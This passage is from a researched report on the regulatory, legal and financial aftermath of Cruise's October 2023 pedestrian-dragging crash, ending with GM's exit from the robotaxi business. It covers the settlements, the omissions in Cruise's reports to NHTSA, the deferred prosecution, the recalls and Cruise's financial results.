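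The presiding officer nevertheless accepted Cruise's modified settlement on June 20, 2024, according to the CPUC's *CPED Monthly Activity Report June 2024* (2024). Claims Journal (2024) reported that the commission described the $112,500 as the maximum penalty it could impose. It was the maximum only under the carrier section, counting one violation a day. *The Drive* ran the headline *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*. The commission also declined to conduct the independent investigation the city had requested, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

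Mason's remark about straightforward facts reasonably answers the city on liability. Cruise had conceded at the hearing that good faith was irrelevant under Rule 1.1, so a longer inquiry into its motives would not have changed whether it broke the rule. A longer inquiry might still have affected the size of the penalty and could have tested Alvarado's claim that he had offered Kong the video.

Cruise's authority to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles remained suspended after the settlement, Carrier Management (2024) reported.

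### The crash reports to NHTSA

Cruise also had a federal duty to report the crash in writing. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires companies to report specified crashes of automated vehicles within one calendar day of learning of them and to update the report on the tenth day. If they later receive important new information, they must file another update by the 15th of the following month. The report form calls for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details."

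Cruise filed its one-day report on October 3, 2023, and its ten-day report on October 11. In both, it omitted that the car had moved again after its first stop. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report until its November 3 update, ten days after acknowledging it publicly in a blog post.

NHTSA already had the Full Video, which showed the dragging, when it received the one-day report that omitted it. But the form required a written description, and Quinn Emanuel had also rejected the idea that a video could replace a full account. In a passage that Luu quotes, the firm called this "a fundamentally flawed approach" for any business to take with its regulators, and described the DMV's suspension as a "self-inflicted wound."

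NHTSA and Cruise settled the matter in September 2024. In the *Consent Order*, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports but omitted it from them. Cruise agreed to the order's terms, including a $1.5 million civil penalty, but the order contains no admission that Cruise broke the law.

Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports, found four others that needed more detail about the crash and the role of its automated driving system, and amended them. All four crashes occurred at low speed and caused no severe injuries or deaths. The review suggests that the missing detail was not unique to the October 2 crash, though Cruise conducted the review itself and the other four crashes were much less serious.

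The order's other terms reached well beyond crash reporting. Cruise had 60 days to submit a plan for complying with the Standing General Order, including steps to make sure that its reports described objectively what the driving system had done. It then had to report to NHTSA every 90 days on:

- the number of cars it ran and the miles they drove in each zip code, with or without a safety driver
- significant updates to the driving software
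- known traffic violations, whether or not police had issued a citation
- the measures it used to judge safety, including thresholds for expanding or cutting back operations

NHTSA could shorten the interval to 60 days. Cruise also had to meet with the agency every quarter, with GM representatives present. The order did not affect NHTSA's separate investigation into possible defects in the driving system.

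NHTSA signed the order on September 26, 2024. Its base term ran for two years from the date the last party signed, ending around late September 2026. The agency could extend some or all of the terms for up to another year if it gave Cruise written notice, with reasons, at least 30 days beforehand. It is unclear whether the agency did so. The order also binds Cruise's parent companies and successors, so GM's exit from the robotaxi business did not by itself end the obligations, although a company with no robotaxis on the road would have had little to include in the quarterly reports.

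### The deferred prosecution agreement

In November 2024, federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged Cruise with providing a false record about the crash to NHTSA with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation. Cruise admitted the charge under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company meets agreed terms.

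Under its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise had to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance program and report to prosecutors on its progress every year. Cruise had paid the fine by November 26, according to *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* (Lee, 2024). The agreement lasts three years, until November 2027, unless prosecutors end it early. If Cruise breaks it during that time, they can proceed with the original charge.

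In deciding how to resolve the case, prosecutors weighed the seriousness of the offense against Cruise's cooperation after it learned of the government's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise had shared some privileged documents, made witnesses available and given the government facts it would not otherwise have had. It had also made sure that the employees it identified as responsible no longer worked there. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* calls the result a "relatively light punishment."

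Cruise also received credit for conducting a thorough internal investigation and publishing the findings. The Quinn Emanuel report therefore appears to have helped Cruise obtain an agreement. Cruise admitted criminal intent in that agreement, although the report had found that intent to mislead regulators had not been established.

### The admission and Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent

The admission and the law firm's finding are hard to reconcile, but the conflict does not extend to Cruise's October 3 videoconference with NHTSA. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California accepted that technical problems had cut the video short during that call, and the charge concerned a false record, not the meeting.

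That record was the written report to NHTSA. In their summary, prosecutors treat the one-day report as the false document, stating that the omission made it "inaccurate and incomplete." They treat the ten-day report as a missed chance to correct the first one.

Prosecutors charged the company, which can form intent only through the people who act for it, but their summary does not identify whose intent the charge was based on. The admission therefore cannot show what any particular lawyer or executive meant to do. An official from the Transportation Department's inspector general's office, which investigated the case with the FBI, said the agreement held "Cruise, LLC and its employees accountable," but the announcement included no charges against individuals.

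An intent to "influence" an investigation would also be enough for the charge, even without an intent to keep the agency from ever learning a fact. This may explain how Cruise could admit the offense although it had sent NHTSA the Full Video on the same day. Its employees may have been willing to hand over the footage but reluctant to describe the dragging in writing. This is a guess about motive, but it would fit the company's reluctance that morning to correct its press statement.

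No court tested Quinn Emanuel's conclusion or Cruise's criminal admission. Cruise hired the law firm, and it made the admission in a deal to avoid prosecution. The admission still deserves more weight than the firm's conclusion about Cruise's written report, because Cruise made it against its own interest. But it does not show that employees intended to deceive the DMV, which received a different briefing and was not part of the charge.

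Before the criminal case, San Francisco's transportation agency, the SFMTA, had already challenged part of Quinn Emanuel's reasoning in comments to the CPUC. It objected to the law firm's use of Cruise's later meeting with city officials as evidence of a "good faith intent to disclose all facts" to regulators. The objection has some force, because Cruise confirmed the dragging to the city only after an official asked about it. When Cruise filed its written report to NHTSA, the only such prompt was the form's request for details of what happened after the crash.

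### The pedestrian's settlement and GM's investors

The pedestrian, who suffered life-threatening injuries, reached a private settlement. SFist reports that Cruise paid $8 million, nearly four times the combined government penalties, but Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* reports that the multimillion-dollar settlement was with GM.

GM also faced questions about what it had told investors. In January 2024 it disclosed investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, but gave no details (Fortune, 2024). It is unclear how the SEC's inquiry ended.

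A private securities fraud case was still running in September 2026. The investors allege that Cruise misrepresented what its robotaxis could do and how close they were to commercial use. According to Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*, Cruise told a federal judge in Michigan that the lead plaintiffs had no standing to sue and should not be allowed to represent a class of investors. The investors' allegations concern the technology and the business, so the admission about a single crash report would not settle them.

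### California's later reporting rules

The CPUC adopted new reporting rules for robotaxi companies on November 7, 2024, a week before the criminal case. The rules partly overlap with Cruise's settlement, but the commission had begun work on them more than four months before the October crash. It traces them to the staff proposal of May 2023, when the main concern was robotaxis that blocked traffic, obstructed public transit or got in the way of emergency crews.

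The rules replaced quarterly totals with data on individual incidents, including the time and place of each collision, citation and complaint. Companies must also report any stop of two minutes or more during passenger service if the car cannot proceed without outside help. They must include shorter stops of at least 30 seconds in monthly fleet totals. This requirement is broader than the one Cruise had sought, because help from a remote operator counts even if nobody has to retrieve the car.

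The commission adopted the approach to crash reporting Cruise had proposed and Waymo had supported. Companies in the deployment program must send it unredacted copies of their NHTSA reports for any crash during passenger service, including while a car is waiting for a ride request. The Standing General Order was due to expire in May 2026 unless NHTSA extended it, so the commission authorized its staff to continue or change the requirement if the order lapsed.

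Sharing the same report avoids duplicate paperwork and gets information to the commission sooner, but it also passes on any omissions. If the rule had applied to the October 2 crash, the commission would have received two reports that left out the dragging. San Francisco's request for standards on complete video addressed that weakness more directly, because the Full Video showed what Cruise's written reports omitted.

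## From the suspension to the end of Cruise's robotaxi business

The DMV's orders applied only to cars operating in California without a human driver. Cruise and GM chose the wider shutdown that followed. Almost 14 months after the orders, GM decided to stop funding robotaxis.

### The nationwide pause

As Hull and Welch reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (2023), Cruise had about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Austin, Houston and Phoenix. The orders therefore suspended driverless use of about two-thirds of the fleet. Two days later, on October 26, Cruise stopped driverless service in the other cities too, saying it wanted to "rebuild public trust." At first it kept running cars with safety drivers.

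Cruise might not have paused its driverless cars when it did without the DMV's suspension. On October 3, safety and engineering staff had asked whether to ground the fleet, and Vogt and West answered that the data did not justify it, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024). The driverless cars ran for three more weeks. Cruise later gave NHTSA several reasons for the pause, including the DMV's decision and a new estimate, finished on October 26, of how often the same kind of collision could recur. That estimate might have led to a pause on its own, but Cruise had kept the cars on the road during the analysis.

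Cruise later extended the halt to cars with safety drivers and cars that people drove manually, which the DMV had not required. General Motors' *Form 10-K* for 2024, its annual report to investors, describes the entire halt as voluntary and dates it to October 2023. That date is too early for part of the halt, because Cruise told NHTSA on November 2 that its supervised test fleet was still operating.

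### The recall of 950 vehicles

Cruise submitted its recall report on November 2. The recall covered 950 vehicles, more than were then in service, because Cruise counted the units that had received the driverless software since October 2021.

The recall concerned the collision detection subsystem, the software that determined whether a car pulled over or stayed in place after a crash. Cruise acknowledged in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the software could wrongly make a car pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path, as happened on October 2.

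Cruise wrote in the filing that the car in the October crash would have stayed still if it had been running the updated software, but did not explain how the new version determines whether to stay still. Cruise had already installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service.

Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It called the crash a "singular incident," but GM had been planning for a much larger business. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had repeated a forecast in June 2023 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. By Cruise's estimate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would have had between one and ten such collisions annually.

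### NHTSA's defect investigation

On October 16, eight days before the suspension, NHTSA had opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It had received reports of two crashes in which pedestrians were injured, including the October 2 crash, and had found two online videos of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The investigation initially covered about 594 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Probes Pedestrian Risks at GM’s Self-Driving Unit Cruise* (2023).

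The agency then analyzed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts ended in a collision and three in an injury. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the Cruise car had tried to avoid the pedestrian in all five collisions.

NHTSA closed the case on January 14, 2025, because the recall addressed the cars' behavior after a collision and Cruise no longer had its driving system on public roads. It did not decide its original question, whether the cars had been careful enough around pedestrians before a collision. Five collisions in 1,113 conflicts is weak evidence of safety, because Cruise selected the reports and NHTSA published no comparison with human drivers.

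A second investigation, into hard braking, had been open since December 2022. At NHTSA's request, Cruise recalled 1,194 cars in August 2024 over software that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up quickly from behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) identifies eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may have been related. Cruise disagreed with the agency's conclusion but filed the recall to settle the matter. It had already reduced the problem through software updates.

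### New leaders and a smaller budget

Vogt resigned in the weeks after the suspension, and his cofounder Dan Kan, the chief product officer, left a day later. Cruise also parted with nine other employees over its handling of the crash. In December 2023 GM cut 24 percent of Cruise's staff, or about 900 people. The layoffs that autumn and winter included two remote assistance operators whom Quinn Emanuel, the law firm investigating the crash, later tried to interview. The firm had to rely on a Cruise employee's notes of what they had said.

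GM executives already held four of the seven seats on Cruise's board before the crash, but GM had left daily operations and relations with regulators to Cruise's managers. After the crash, GM appointed Craig Glidden, its head of legal affairs, to run Cruise as co-president with Mo Elshenawy, a Cruise engineering executive. Cruise's new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, could veto any step in the return to the road, including the use of manually driven cars. GM's head of product safety joined Kenner's meetings with NHTSA.

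GM also cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. Cruise stopped giving employees stock, and the price GM offered for the shares they already held fell from about $25 to $11 or $12, a former employee told Mathews.

In June 2024 Cruise hired a new chief executive, Marc Whitten, who had worked as an Xbox engineer (Liedtke, 2024, *GM brings in Xbox engineer as CEO*). The same month it indefinitely delayed the Origin, a van without a steering wheel or pedals that GM had built for the robotaxi service. Cruise recorded a charge of $631 million, mostly to write off Origin assets.

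### The attempted return

Cruise returned to the road in Phoenix in spring 2024, first with people driving the cars. On May 14 the software began driving again, with a safety driver aboard. Kenner planned to map each city again, then offer rides with a safety driver, and only later remove the driver. Some former employees who thought Cruise had expanded too quickly welcomed the slower pace.

The return included Texas, where Cruise still planned at the end of 2024 to take the drivers out of its cars and charge fares in the first quarter of 2025, according to TTNews' *GM’s Cruise to Slash 1,000 Jobs as Robotaxi Service Shutters*. GM ended the robotaxi business before that happened.

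In California, Cruise sent the DMV its answers about reinstatement in early April 2024, more than five months after the suspension. The department was still reviewing them in mid-May. It does not appear to have reinstated either driverless permit before GM gave up the business.

### GM's decision to leave

On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It cited the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market." GM's statement, *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024), mentions neither the crash nor the suspension. GM expected the change to cut spending by more than $1 billion a year.

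The decision came as a surprise. According to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024), GM executives had said for more than a year that the robotaxis would return and that GM remained committed to Cruise. GM had paid $1 billion for Cruise in 2016 and had since spent more than $10 billion on it.

GM owned about 90 percent of Cruise at the time and bought out the remaining shareholders in February 2025. That month it cut about half of Cruise's staff, who had numbered nearly 2,300 at the end of 2024. Glidden told employees in an email that Cruise's staffing needs had "dramatically changed" with the move away from ride-hailing, NBC New York reported. Whitten and Kenner were among the executives who left.

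### From robotaxis to personal cars

GM combined the remaining Cruise engineers with its own driver-assistance team. GM's *Form 10-K* for 2025 describes Cruise as a wholly owned subsidiary that now develops automated driving for personal vehicles. The combined team builds on Super Cruise, GM's existing system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads but requires them to keep paying attention. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 GM expected Super Cruise to bring in about $2 billion a year within five years.

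The next step is "eyes-off" driving, in which the driver can look away from the road. GM plans to offer it first on an electric SUV, the Cadillac Escalade IQ, with highway use possible as early as 2028. In October 2026 it extended the plan to some gasoline-powered full-size SUVs and light-duty pickups but gave no schedule, according to EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving* (2026). These are among GM's most profitable vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets ‘Eyes-Off’ Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). GM would sell the technology to car buyers, so it would not have to pay for and run a fleet of taxis.

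### How far the suspension explains GM's exit

GM didn't mention the suspension in its explanation, but the suspension contributed to both of the reasons it gave. Cruise needed more time partly because it had gone more than a year without driverless service and about six months without even supervised road testing. Meanwhile, Waymo kept expanding. David Whiston, an analyst at Morningstar, described the problem in May 2024: "When you're standing still, and Waymo's moving forward—it's a big difference." By December 2024, Waymo was operating in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix and preparing to enter Miami, Austin and Atlanta.

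Cruise also lost its founders, much of its senior management and the trust of its regulators. Some of that damage came from the crash and Cruise's handling of it, and would probably have followed even if the DMV had not suspended the permits. NHTSA, for instance, had already begun its investigation.

The DMV caused only part of the delay. It had no power over Cruise's cars in Texas and Arizona, and Cruise had a fix for the pullover fault by November 2, 2023, six months before it resumed supervised driving. But it would have been difficult for Cruise to run driverless cars elsewhere while California was accusing it of misrepresentation, and Cruise cited the DMV's decision when it explained the pause. The suspension put Cruise under pressure to stop nationwide, but Cruise and GM decided how long to stay off the road outside California.

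The lost fares hardly mattered, as Cruise's results before and after the suspension show. The figures below come from General Motors' annual report for 2024, its *GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025) and, for 2025, its *Segment Reporting*. The nine-month figures are the annual totals minus the fourth quarter. The losses are before interest and taxes and exclude restructuring charges.

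| Period | Cruise's revenue | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $102 million | $1.89 billion |
| January–September 2023 | $77 million | $1.90 billion |
| October–December 2023 | $25 million | $0.79 billion |
| January–September 2024 | $76 million | $1.28 billion |
| October–December 2024 | $181 million | $0.42 billion |
| 2025 | $1 million | $0.27 billion |

Cruise's revenue stayed at about $25 million a quarter after the taxis stopped running, so very little of it can have come from passengers. GM reclassified most of it as interest and other non-operating income in its consolidated accounts.

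Cruise was already losing heavily before the crash, with slightly larger losses in the first nine months of 2023, which ended two days before it, than in all of 2022. After the suspension, its losses fell from $2.7 billion in 2023 to $1.7 billion in 2024, mainly because GM had cut Cruise's spending. The shutdown brought one-time costs, including $529 million in charges for the pause in 2023 and $522 million when GM ended the robotaxi work. The 2025 loss was lower still, but the drop overstates the saving because GM moved the combined engineering work into its North American division.

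GM had also been taking on more of Cruise's costs since well before the crash. In March 2022 it bought the Japanese investor SoftBank's preferred shares in Cruise for $2.1 billion and invested another $1.35 billion in SoftBank's place. By the end of 2024 Cruise could not have continued for long without more money from GM. Its operations had used $2.2 billion in cash that year, and it had $308 million left even after GM lent it $0.9 billion and invested another $0.4 billion.

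GM could have afforded to keep funding Cruise. It earned $6 billion in 2024 and spent $7.1 billion buying back shares, on top of a $10 billion buyback it had paid for in December 2023. GM linked the exit to its "capital allocation priorities," and on that view, the question was whether Cruise would ever earn an adequate return. Richard Bishop, an industry consultant, thought Cruise could have built a large fleet, but told Mathews that profitability was "way out there with a lot of uncertainty." Ford and Volkswagen had already backed away from their own expensive robotaxi plans, so a carmaker could reach this decision without a suspension in California.

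Former employees' accounts also suggest that Cruise might not have grown smoothly even without the October crash. One told Mathews that the cars "were not ready" and froze at intersections. Another said that Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the 2022 launch and had reduced or stopped the fleet when small problems appeared. Both accounts may be accurate, since the criticism grew stronger in 2023, when Vogt was pushing to expand quickly. One person recalled an internal target of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of that year. Some also remembered pressure from GM to get more cars on the road and a feeling that Waymo was already ahead.

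GM's conduct in the 14 months between the suspension and its exit is evidence that the suspension was not the only cause. GM had an obvious opportunity to leave in late 2023, but instead it replaced Cruise's managers, hired a new chief executive, invested more than $1 billion and prepared for paid rides in Texas. By the time GM quit, Cruise had also settled the state and federal cases over its disclosures.

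But before October 2023, GM showed little sign of planning to leave the robotaxi business. On the morning of the suspension, Barra told analysts that Cruise planned to launch with Honda in Tokyo in 2026. Without the suspension, GM would probably have funded the robotaxis beyond 2024, while Cruise still had paying passengers in San Francisco and a chance of keeping up with Waymo. At its early 2023 pace, Cruise would also have been losing about $2.5 billion a year. Its public target was $1 billion in revenue by 2025, and if it had fallen well short, GM would have faced much the same decision.
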